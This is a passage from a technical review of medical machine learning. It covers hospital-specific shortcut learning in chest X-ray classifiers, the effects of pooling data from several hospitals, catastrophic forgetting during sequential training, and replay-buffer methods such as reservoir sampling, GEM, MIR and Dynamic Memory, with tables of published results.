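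To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000, each with half its data from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below shows the AUROC expected from ranking by hospital alone, calculated from the disease rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | Hospital alone | Network, merged test data | Network, Indiana |
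|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score on merged data rose with the gap in disease rates, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot be the whole explanation. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals extend about 0.09 on either side of each score. The network trained on all the original data from both hospitals scored highest of the three in Indiana, at 0.815, but given this uncertainty it may not have been the best. The study gives strong evidence that a score on merged data is a poor predictor of performance at a new hospital, but weaker evidence that pooling makes a network perform worse there.

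Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which hospital system an image came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians place to show the patient's left or right side were strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

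Data from a single hospital can contain the same kind of shortcut. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error on 6,254 portable scans. The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. Labelling also contributed to the gap in pneumonia rates between hospitals, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's scans from radiology reports counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. The pooled data therefore combined prevalence shift with some concept shift.

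### When adding a hospital lowers accuracy

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested pooling on a larger scale, with nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and four public collections of chest X-rays, each treated as a hospital. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on held-out patients from the two collections. The second network had an apparent advantage, since its training data came from both hospitals in the test.

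They measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals and took the lowest of the four figures as the worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When they cut the combined data to the size of the original dataset, it fell in 51% of settings, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

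If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model can guess that patients at A are ill and patients at B are healthy. The guess is right for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, whom Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group. It is wrong for the leftover group, which is healthy patients at A and ill patients at B. Better detection of disease shouldn't lower accuracy in either group. Reliance on the hospital should raise accuracy in the shortcut group and lower it in the leftover group, which happened in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

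The networks also learned to represent the hospital without being trained to identify it. A simple classifier could use their internal features to identify the source of an image almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the network's training. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy in identifying the disease. An 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough to distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

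Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold for an alarm, so the 43% is not the share of settings in which networks became worse at recognising disease. In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, if a network used the factor of 43 correctly, an image would need a likelihood ratio above 82 to reach a 50% risk at the NIH, but only 1.9 at Mount Sinai. The network would then miss many ill patients at the NIH and raise many false alarms at Mount Sinai, even if it ranked patients within each hospital as well as before. Separate thresholds for the two hospitals could undo much of this, but they would not help a third hospital that had no data from which to choose its own.

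In a more recent study, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), pooling made the model worse at ranking suspicious images above normal ones. The study began with mammograms from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare, and added only abnormal mammograms from two other collections, so every image from outside was positive. The AUROC on Canadian patients fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images the model found fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

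When the images were prepared in the same way, a classifier told the three collections apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998). However, recognising the source may not be the only cause of the loss. Each training batch contained 20 positive images regardless of origin, so outside cases replaced some of the Canadian ones. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also trained only the last layer of the network, and retraining the whole network might give a different result.

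### Balancing disease rates

Balancing the disease rate across hospitals in the training data stops the hospital from predicting the diagnosis, but it does not always improve the model. Compton and colleagues balanced the rates by discarding images, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease. In the 47 settings where adding a second hospital's data had done harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45, but only 33 of those did better than training on one hospital. In the 61 settings where the added data had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26.

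One reason is that balancing discards data. To raise the NIH's pneumonia rate to Mount Sinai's 34.2%, a developer would have to discard 98% of the 110,767 NIH images without pneumonia, leaving about 2,600. Compton and colleagues found that training on two balanced hospitals was worse than training on one in 27% of settings when balancing shrank the dataset, and in 16% when they held its size constant. Balancing helped most when the hospitals' original disease rates were far apart.

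The other reason is that the hospital can still matter for reading an image when disease rates are equal. Suppose that pneumonia and one hospital's scanner both make part of the lung look whiter. A white patch is then stronger evidence of pneumonia in an image from the other hospital, so a network still gains from guessing the hospital, and makes mistakes when it guesses badly. Compton and colleagues draw on a theoretical result that balancing can fail in this way when the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. In their tests it failed most often for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and the hospital was also hardest to identify from the networks trained on that label (93% accuracy, against 99%).

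Methods that change the training procedure have also had mixed results. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a network trained to remove information about the hospital from its features. This made it harder for a classifier to identify the hospital, but only sometimes raised the AUROC at other hospitals.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used decision trees to predict antibiotic resistance from the records of four American hospital systems. At one system, the study compared ordinary pooling with a method that concentrates training on the hospital with the highest loss. The median AUROC was 0.720 with ordinary pooling and 0.711 with the other method. Adding the patient's hospital as an input to the pooled model changed the median AUROC by less than 0.001. This is weak evidence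 against a shortcut, because the study measured AUROC within each hospital, where a factor common to all patients has no effect.

### When more hospitals help

Pooling often improves accuracy. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (2023) reports that models trained on several groups of patients can do significantly better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group. This is probably because a pattern specific to one hospital is less useful for lowering the loss when the training data also include hospitals where it doesn't hold. But pooling doesn't discourage the model from recognising the hospital if disease rates differ enough between hospitals that knowing the hospital helps predict the disease.

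*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* also describes a way to use X-rays from several hospitals without their diagnoses. The network first learned general features from these unlabelled images, and then a simple classifier learned from one hospital's labelled images to detect pneumonia. Using several hospitals in the first stage raised the AUROC at other hospitals by about 0.095. The first stage cannot teach a link between hospital and diagnosis because it includes no diagnoses, although the features may still reveal the hospital.

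Whether adding another hospital's data helps depends partly on how similar the two hospitals' patients and records are. Shen, Raji and Chen (*The Data Addition Dilemma*, 2024) studied the prediction of death in intensive-care units at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. In the examples they give, adding one hospital's data to another's changed the AUROC of a simple statistical model by anything from a gain of 0.08 to a loss of 0.01.

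To choose in advance which hospitals' data to add, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. At one hospital, the AUROC was 0.842 with local data alone, 0.855 after adding data from the three closest hospitals and 0.826 after adding data from the three most distant. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict which hospitals' data would transfer well. The distance measure did, but only weakly (correlation −0.30), so it can help decide which hospitals to try first, but the choice still needs testing. At another hospital, a neural network, which can benefit more from extra data, improved slightly even with data from the three most distant hospitals.

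Outside data also help less when a hospital has enough data of its own. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes, and tested them separately at each system. Networks trained on a system's own data had a mean AUROC of 0.810. Training on all three systems raised this only to 0.816, while using a network from one system at another lowered it to 0.785. A shared network trained without exchanging records was most useful to systems with little data, and local networks became competitive at about 3,000 training examples. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using intensive-care data from Dresden and Boston,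 that outside data were useful when local data were very scarce or absent, and that locally trained models were generally better otherwise.

Pooling can protect a hospital with no labelled data from relying on a poorly chosen single collection. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained networks on two of three small collections of eye photographs and tested them on the third. The mean AUROC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one collection. Pooling scored 0.034 higher than the worse of the two single collections and 0.048 lower than the better one, but identifying the better one requires labelled images from the new hospital.

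Even data from many hospitals may cover too narrow a range. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten types of network to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The networks performed adequately on British patients, including those at a hospital left out of training, but poorly on images from a hospital in Spain. The Spanish images were hand-picked, already cropped and taken with one type of scanner, so differences in how researchers assembled the data may account for part of the drop.

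### Joint training as a reference point

Continual-learning studies usually treat joint training as the upper point of comparison. These results complicate that practice, because a network trained jointly on hospitals with different disease rates can score highly on merged test data by telling the hospitals apart. Suppose a continual-learning method matched Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network at each hospital, with an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, but had not learned to rank one hospital's patients above the other's. On merged test data it would fall well short of the joint network's 0.931, and a reader might wrongly attribute the gap to forgetting. Testing each hospital separately and averaging the scores, as in the final average described earlier, avoids this error and gives the joint network 0.769.

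Joint training also does not set an upper limit on accuracy. A network trained at one hospital can do better there than one trained on several, so a continual-learning method could beat joint training without any error in the experiment. This might be partly because a network that trains on one hospital at a time never trains on both disease rates at once, so it has less opportunity to learn the shortcut. Mixing stored examples from earlier hospitals into later training restores some of that opportunity. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate network for each hospital alongside the jointly trained one, and an external hospital to test whether any of them has learned more about the disease than about where the images came from.

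## How training on one hospital after another causes forgetting

Training on one hospital at a time may weaken that shortcut. But once training moves to the second hospital, the loss no longer depends on the first hospital's patients, so accuracy at the first hospital can collapse while the training loss keeps falling.

### Shuffled and ordered data

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of patients and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. A setting called the learning rate, h, controls the size of the step.

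Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, explains that if batches come from a shuffled mixture of hospitals A and B, their average gradient equals the gradient of the loss over all patients. A batch of mostly B's patients may push the weights in a direction that harms accuracy on A's, but later batches correct this. If all of A's patients come first and all of B's afterwards, the average gradient in the second stage is that of B's loss alone. Hadsell, in *Continual Learning in Complex Environments*, describes training as a tug-of-war in which each example pulls each weight up or down. The weights can settle where the pulls balance if the data are shuffled, but when the model trains on B after A, no examples from A remain to oppose the pull of B's.

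Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed severe forgetting even after a little training on new data. Early researchers had hoped that the damage would be mild. Van de Ven and colleagues recount a 1986 suggestion that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained the same network on 20 tasks, either with all the data shuffled together or one task after another. Each task had 1,000 images of handwritten digits, rotated by an angle that differed between tasks. With shuffled data, average accuracy rose from 83% after one pass through the data to 89% after five. With one task after another, accuracy fell from 53% with one pass per task to 43% with five, and backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on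 later ones, worsened from −0.08 to −0.40.

### How one training step raises the old loss

Write g_A for the gradient of the old hospital's loss and g_B for the gradient of the new one's. A training step at B changes the weights by −h × g_B. If the step is small, the change in either loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights. (To compute a dot product, multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the results.) This gives

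change in old loss ≈ −h × (g_A · g_B)

change in new loss ≈ −h × (g_B · g_B)

The dot product of g_B with itself is a sum of squares, so a small enough step lowers the new loss. The old loss falls if g_A · g_B is positive and rises if it is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the first case transfer and the second interference.

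If a network has two weights, an old gradient of (1, 0), a new gradient of (−0.8, 0.6) and a learning rate of 0.1, the dot product of the gradients is −0.8. A step on the new data therefore raises the old loss by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and lowers the new loss by 0.1 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.10. If the batch had held equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, the gradient would have been the average, (0.1, 0.3), and the step would have lowered both losses by 0.01, which is a tenth of the fall in B's loss when the batch held only B's patients.

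When training at A has fully converged, g_A is close to zero, so the first step at B does almost no harm. The harm grows as the weights move away. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, A's loss is w² and B's loss is (w − 1)². Training at A ends at w = 0. Once training at B has moved the weight to 0.2, A's gradient is 0.4 and B's is −1.6, so a step that lowers B's loss raises A's. Fine-tuning continues to w = 1, where A's loss is 1, whereas joint training would stop at w = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25. A network with millions of weights often has settings that suit both hospitals much better than this compromise, but training on B's loss alone does not favor them.

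Two patients' data can interfere only through weights that affect the loss for both. Riemer and colleagues point out that transfer depends on the same shared weights, so using separate weights for each patient removes transfer along with interference.

### Why medical tasks conflict

Hospitals often label different findings. If hospital B doesn't label a finding and developers treat it as absent, every image from B trains the network to stop reporting it. If they instead leave the finding out of the loss, its output weights stay the same, but the layers that feed them still change. Training on a sequence of new diseases can cause especially severe forgetting. In the ECG study by Kiyasseh and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC on one task from about 0.92 to 0.30.

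If hospital B uses a different scanner, training there can interfere with what the model learned at hospital A, even when the labels match. The training adjusts the model's early layers to how edges and textures look on B's scanner, and a small change in those layers can affect many diagnoses at A.

Some of the forgetting comes from batch normalisation, which many image networks use, rather than from changes to the weights. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs over the batch and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these statistics to use on new patients. With a common setting, each batch contributes 10% to the running average and the previous value contributes 90%. After 50 batches from B, A's statistics account for only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the stored values, so the network normalises A's images as if they came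 from B. The dot product above doesn't capture this effect because gradient descent doesn't update the running averages.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Batch-Norm statistics in addressing catastrophic forgetting*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2020) measured forgetting in a network that grades breast density on mammograms. They trained it on 103,890 images from many institutions, then fine-tuned it on data from one more. They measured its agreement with radiologists by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa on the original data fell from 0.669 to 0.164, whereas training on both datasets together gave about 0.67 on each. Keeping the original normalisation statistics during fine-tuning prevented part of the loss. In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern when they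 moved training from one type of mammography machine to another.

A shared output layer also drifts towards the latest hospital's prevalence. Before the layer converts a score into a probability, it adds a constant called the bias. With the usual loss for yes-or-no diagnoses, the gradient for the bias is the average predicted probability minus the share of patients who are ill. Training therefore adjusts the bias until the two match at the current hospital. Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia at Mount Sinai and then trains at the NIH, where pneumonia was much rarer. If the bias alone accounts for the difference, every patient's predicted odds fall by a factor of 43, the ratio of the odds of pneumonia at the two hospitals. A Mount Sinai image that should get a probability of 50% then gets 2.3%, and alarms with fixed thresholds would miss many patients. Backward transfer measured by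 AUROC would still be zero, because the ranking of patients doesn't change.

### Fine-tuning from one chest X-ray collection to another

Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020) ran an early controlled test in *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*. They trained a network on the NIH's X-rays, then continued training it on 226,483 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each collection had labels for 14 findings, seven of which were in both. The loss at each stage included only the findings labelled in the current collection, except in one of the methods below.

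The study compared fine-tuning and joint training with two methods that don't store old images. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing the weights that most affected the old task. Learning without forgetting (LWF) first records the old network's outputs on the new images, then trains the network to reproduce them while it learns the new labels. The table gives average AUROCs over five runs.

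| Training on the Boston data | NIH | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.771 | 0.825 |
| EWC | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| LWF | 0.811 | 0.824 |
| Joint training | 0.819 | 0.826 |

The original network's average in Boston covers only the seven shared findings it could predict there, while the later averages cover all 14, so the gain is not quite a like-for-like comparison. The benefit is clearer for one shared finding, an enlarged heart, whose AUROC in Boston rose from 0.760 to about 0.83.

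At the NIH, the loss averaged 0.040 but varied widely between findings. After fine-tuning, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.870, the same as with joint training. For hernia, which had no labels in the Boston data, it was 0.613, compared with 0.918 for joint training. Hernia alone accounts for nearly half the gap in average AUROC between fine-tuning and joint training. The AUROC was also well below joint training for fibrosis and emphysema, but not for infiltration, although all three were unlabelled in the Boston data.

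The LWF result supports the explanation that missing labels caused much of the damage. Lenga and colleagues applied the LWF penalty only to the seven findings without Boston labels, which was enough to restore the NIH average to its original level. LWF worked less well in *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), which trained on the Boston collection and then on another called CheXpert. Judging from the paper's figures, AUROC fell by about 0.07 with LWF and about 0.13 with EWC.

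Larger and newer models also forget. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports a test of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Fine-tuning the model on eye images and then on pathology images reduced its performance on the eye data by more than 50%, even though the method used, standard LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. A variant that divides these weights among several specialised groups lost only 5%.

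### Stability and the ability to learn

Measures against forgetting can make a network worse at learning from new data, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability means keeping what the network has learned, and plasticity means being able to learn more. In the two-weight example, a developer could protect A by removing the part of the new gradient that opposes the old one, leaving (0, 0.6). The old loss would then stay the same, but the new loss would fall by 0.036 instead of 0.10. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method adjusts each step in this way, using stored examples from earlier tasks to estimate the old gradients.

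In the breast-density study, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the balance by changing the strength of the EWC penalty while keeping the original normalisation statistics. At a strength of 1, kappa was 0.660 on the original data and 0.622 at the new institution. At 100,000, it was 0.668 on the original data but only 0.231 at the new institution, down from 0.562 before any fine-tuning. They attribute the low score to the network's inability to learn the new data, but that alone can't explain why the score fell.

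Hadsell notes that a network of fixed size cannot retain everything it learns over an arbitrarily long sequence of tasks. An alternative aim is fast recovery, in which the network may forget an old task if a few new examples can restore its performance. In a hospital, the network would still perform poorly until those examples arrived, and someone would have to notice that it needed them.

### Where in the network forgetting occurs

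If only some layers cause most of the forgetting, developers could change only the others. Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*. They trained a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, first to outline the uterus, fibroids and cysts on MRI scans, then to outline endometrial tumours on combined PET and CT scans. A U-Net's encoder reduces the image in stages to a compact representation called the bottleneck, and its decoder expands that representation back to full size.

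Each task had its own output layer, and the MRI output layer stayed fixed during the second task, so any forgetting came from changes in the shared part of the network. Saqib and colleagues started each run from the same MRI-trained network. They first allowed only the bottleneck to change, then added matching pairs of encoder and decoder blocks, working outwards from the bottleneck. The table shows the results, with the same learning rate in every run.

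| Shared parts trained on PET/CT | Weights trained (millions) | Dice lost on MRI | Dice on PET/CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Bottleneck | 5.5 | −0.001 | 0.280 |
| Bottleneck and 1 pair | 19.8 | 0.018 | 0.606 |
| Bottleneck and 2 pairs | 33.9 | 0.271 | 0.733 |
| Bottleneck and 3 pairs | 42.5 | 0.632 | 0.786 |
| Bottleneck and 4 pairs | 44.2 | 0.635 | 0.815 |
| Bottleneck and 5 pairs | 44.4 | 0.638 | 0.838 |
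| All | 44.4 | 0.640 | 0.866 |

Training only the bottleneck preserved performance on the MRI task, but the network learned little about tumours, and nothing in one of three repeated runs. Adding the second and third pairs removed almost all performance on MRI. The PET/CT score was already 0.786 by then, so the outer blocks added some new learning, and there was little MRI performance left to lose.

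The average change per trained weight was similar in every row, so it cannot explain the differences in forgetting. When Saqib and colleagues lowered the learning rate for the five-pair version to bring its average change closer to that of the bottleneck alone, it still lost 0.638. Training more blocks also increases the total change across the network, which they did not hold constant. But this version's total change was only 9% larger than the two-pair version's, while its forgetting was more than twice as large.

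They then gave each block its own learning rate. Before training on the new task, they measured the gradient in each block relative to the size of its weights, and assigned lower rates to blocks with larger relative gradients. This slowed learning in every block outside the bottleneck. The table gives averages over three runs, first with the shared rate and then with separate rates.

| Shared parts trained | Dice lost on MRI | Dice on PET/CT |
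|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck and 1 pair | 0.020 → 0.003 | 0.602 → 0.600 |
| Bottleneck and 2 pairs | 0.363 → 0.045 | 0.740 → 0.724 |
| Bottleneck and 3 pairs | 0.624 → 0.199 | 0.785 → 0.773 |
| All | 0.640 → 0.640 | 0.865 → 0.863 |

With two trained pairs, separate learning rates prevented most of the forgetting but lowered Dice on the new task by 0.016. Smaller steps explain part of the benefit. In a single run, cutting the shared rate to a quarter of its value reduced forgetting from 0.271 to 0.098 without lowering the PET/CT score. Separate rates reduced forgetting further, to 0.025, even though they changed the weights slightly more on average. Most of that change was in the bottleneck, whereas the lower shared rate concentrated the change in the outermost trained pair. But separate rates did not protect against forgetting when the whole network could change.

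These tasks differ in scan type and in the structures to outline, so the result may not apply to two hospitals that use similar scans for the same diagnosis. A second test, from one MRI dataset to another, also showed more forgetting when more blocks could change, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the type of MRI scan after looking at results on the test patients. Both tests used the same network design and began with the same task.

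### When forgetting matters

Losing accuracy on old data harms patients only if the updated model will be used on similar data again. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on evaluating medical devices that adapt over time, treats poor performance on earlier datasets as a possible concern when those datasets represent part of the population the device currently serves.

Forgetting therefore matters if hospital A will use the model after it has been trained on hospital B's data. It also matters when old kinds of cases return, such as influenza the next season or a scan from an older machine. A rare disease may be absent from the latest year's data but appear the following year. The hernia result shows how a model could become unable to detect such a disease while its average accuracy hardly changes. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned model may no longer meet the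 standard on the test set that supported its regulatory approval.

Losing accuracy on images from an old scanner does no clinical harm if the hospital has removed the scanner and no longer needs to analyse those images. Losing accuracy on hospital A's images is also harmless if hospital A keeps the original model and only hospital B uses the fine-tuned copy. After a concept shift, such as the arrival of an effective new treatment, keeping the old knowledge can even do harm.

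Public records suggest that few medical devices had been at risk of this problem by 2024. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 416 AI devices and found at least one reported update for 101 of them, but reported retraining on new data for only six.

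## Replay buffers for medical data

When a network trained at one hospital is trained further at another, it loses accuracy on the first hospital's patients because the loss no longer includes them. In replay, developers keep a buffer of examples from earlier tasks, usually with their labels, and mix them into later training. The method is simple and often works well, but in medicine the buffer is a collection of patient records, and privacy rules may prohibit developers from keeping it.

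### The basic algorithm

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, set out the usual procedure. Training starts with an empty buffer and repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of new examples.
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Compute the gradient over both batches together and change the weights once.
4. Add some of the new examples to the buffer, replacing stored ones if it is full.

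In the earlier example with two weights, a step on new examples alone lowered the new loss by 0.10 but raised the old one. A step on equal numbers of old and new examples lowered each loss by 0.01. Replay therefore slows new learning when the two gradients conflict. Developers can adjust the balance between old and new examples. For instance, if old examples made up four ninths of the gradient, the old loss would stay the same and the new loss would fall by 0.02.

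Replay would be equivalent to joint training if the buffer could hold all the earlier data, as *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) points out. A small buffer represents a whole hospital with a few of its patients, and training repeats them many times. If training draws equally from 100 stored images and 10,000 new ones, it uses each stored image about 100 times for every pass through the new data.

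Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected this repetition to cause overfitting, in which the network learns the stored examples but still forgets others like them. Chaudhry and colleagues found otherwise on four benchmarks of handwritten digits and photographs. On one set of small photographs, storing one example per class raised final accuracy by about 15 percentage points over methods without a buffer, and storing 13 per class raised it by about 28. They suggest that training on new data makes the network less likely to fit the peculiarities of the stored examples. These networks saw each new example only once and received the task label at test time. Clinical networks usually make many passes through their data, which increases the risk of overfitting.

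Replay also assumes that the stored labels are still correct, so after a concept shift it keeps training the model on outdated labels. Labels can also change when the model's purpose changes. *Continual Learning on Auxiliary tasks via Replayed Experiences* describes a model that first learns to predict a rare event such as cardiac arrest, and then learns from clinicians' live assessments of risk. Its method adapts replay to the difference in label distribution between the two tasks.

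### Choosing which examples to store

A hospital's data arrive over years, and nobody knows in advance how many examples there will be. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of such a stream. A buffer with room for M examples stores the first M. After that, the software stores the nth example with probability M/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored example.

Every example seen so far then has the same probability, M/n, of being in the buffer. An earlier example was there with probability M/(n−1) before the latest arrival. The newcomer displaces it with probability M/n × 1/M = 1/n, so it remains with probability

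M/(n−1) × (n−1)/n = M/n

Because every example has an equal chance of being stored, the buffer tends to have the same proportions as the stream. A finding present in 1% of images gets an average of one place in a buffer of 100 and has a 37% chance of getting none. A network could then forget a rare condition, as happened with hernia in the chest X-ray experiment, even though it was using replay.

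Chaudhry and colleagues found that reservoir sampling worked best in their tests unless the buffer had room for fewer than three examples per class. In very small buffers, it often discarded whole classes from earlier tasks, and methods that reserve equal space for each class did better, by about 3.5 percentage points in one test. They suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a method that reserves equal space once some classes become scarce in the buffer.

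Discarding the oldest examples first is much worse than reservoir sampling. Ullah, Seo and Kim (2026), in *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation*, trained a network on three collections of heart images in turn, with a buffer of 1,800 images. After training on all three, the Dice score on the first collection was 0.887 with reservoir sampling, 0.339 with a buffer that discarded its oldest images first, and 0.327 with fine-tuning and no buffer. In the buffer that discarded its oldest images, those from the second collection had probably replaced those from the first before training on the third began.

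The choice of which examples to store can also depend on information from training. CLOPS, a method for ECGs, learns a weight for each example and uses these weights to choose which ones to store.

### Gradient episodic memory and maximally interfered retrieval

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses stored examples only to check each training step. At each step it computes the gradient g for the new task and a gradient gₖ for each old task k, using a separate set of stored examples for each old task. If every dot product g · gₖ is zero or positive, the step shouldn't raise the loss on any old task, and GEM takes it unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces g with the closest vector whose dot product with every gₖ is at least zero.

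In the two-weight example, this adjustment kept the old task's loss constant and lowered the new task's loss by 0.036, compared with 0.01 under equal replay. GEM therefore learns the new task faster in this case but does not improve performance on the old one.

On the 20 tasks of rotated digits, GEM reached 89% accuracy after five passes per task, the same as training on shuffled data, compared with 43% for fine-tuning. But it took 135 seconds to train, compared with 11 for fine-tuning, mainly because it computes a gradient for every old task at every step. It also requires a task label for each stored example.

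Chaudhry and colleagues compared ordinary replay with a version of GEM that needs less computation because it checks one combined gradient. On the small photographs, replay was 1.7 percentage points more accurate with one stored example per class and more than 5 points more accurate with 13. They argue that only preventing losses on old tasks from rising leaves the network undertrained on those tasks, because it trains on each example just once. That argument is weaker when developers train on each task until the loss stops falling.

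Maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), described in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval* (Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues, 2019), replays the stored examples that a training step on new data would harm most. Such a step may leave the loss on many old examples unchanged or even lower it, so replaying those examples gains little. MIR makes a trial update on the new batch alone, draws perhaps 50 stored examples at random, and computes each one's loss with the old and the trial weights. It then discards the trial update and trains on the new batch together with the 10 stored examples whose loss rose most. For example, it would replay a stored X-ray whose loss rose from 0.2 to 0.9 rather than one whose loss fell from 0.8 to 0.7.

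MIR beat random selection on benchmarks of digits and photographs, but it had almost no advantage in Ullah and colleagues' heart study. Its average final Dice there was 0.853, compared with 0.850 for reservoir sampling with random replay. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Dynamic Memory and changes of scanner

*Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to adapt the replay buffer to medical images. Its method, Dynamic Memory, is designed for a stream of images in which the scanner changes without notice, so it receives no task labels. The buffer is meant to keep images in as many visual styles as possible.

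To measure style, the software passes each image through a fixed network that earlier learned from everyday photographs. A layer of this network produces N feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one feature, such as a texture, appears at each position. Let fᵢ be the values of map i written as a list, and let P be the number of positions. The Gram matrix has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = (fᵢ · fⱼ) / (N × P)

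An entry in the matrix is large when features i and j are strong in the same places. The dot product sums over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. It therefore reflects the look of a scan more than the arrangement of the anatomy. The distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences between their matrix entries, divided by N² and added up over several layers.

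Once the buffer is full, every new image replaces the stored image closest to it in style, so images from a new scanner soon start to replace each other and images in older styles stay. Each training batch combines new images that the network does badly on with random images from the buffer.

An optional module sorts images into pseudo-domains, groups with a similar style that stand in for the unknown scanners. For each group, the software fits a detector that recognises images unlike those in the group. It keeps images that fit no group in a separate store until there are enough similar ones to form a new group. Each pseudo-domain is allotted an equal share of the buffer, so four would get 32 places each in a buffer of 128. In one run with lung scans, the module found five pseudo-domains. One matched a real source, two contained a mix of images from two other sources, and two didn't clearly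 match any source.

Perkonigg and colleagues tested the method with a buffer of 128 images. In the first test, a network outlined two heart chambers and the heart muscle on MRI slices from four manufacturers' scanners. The network trained fully on images from scanner A, then on a stream that moved gradually from A to D. The table gives the Dice score at the end of the stream, averaged over five runs.

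| Method | A | B | C | D | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 | −0.018 |
| Random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 0.786 | 0.738 | 0.792 | 0.850 | −0.014 |
| Dynamic Memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
| With pseudo-domains | 0.799 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.844 | 0.003 |
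| GEM | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.846 | −0.005 |
| MIR | 0.798 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| Joint training | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 | – |

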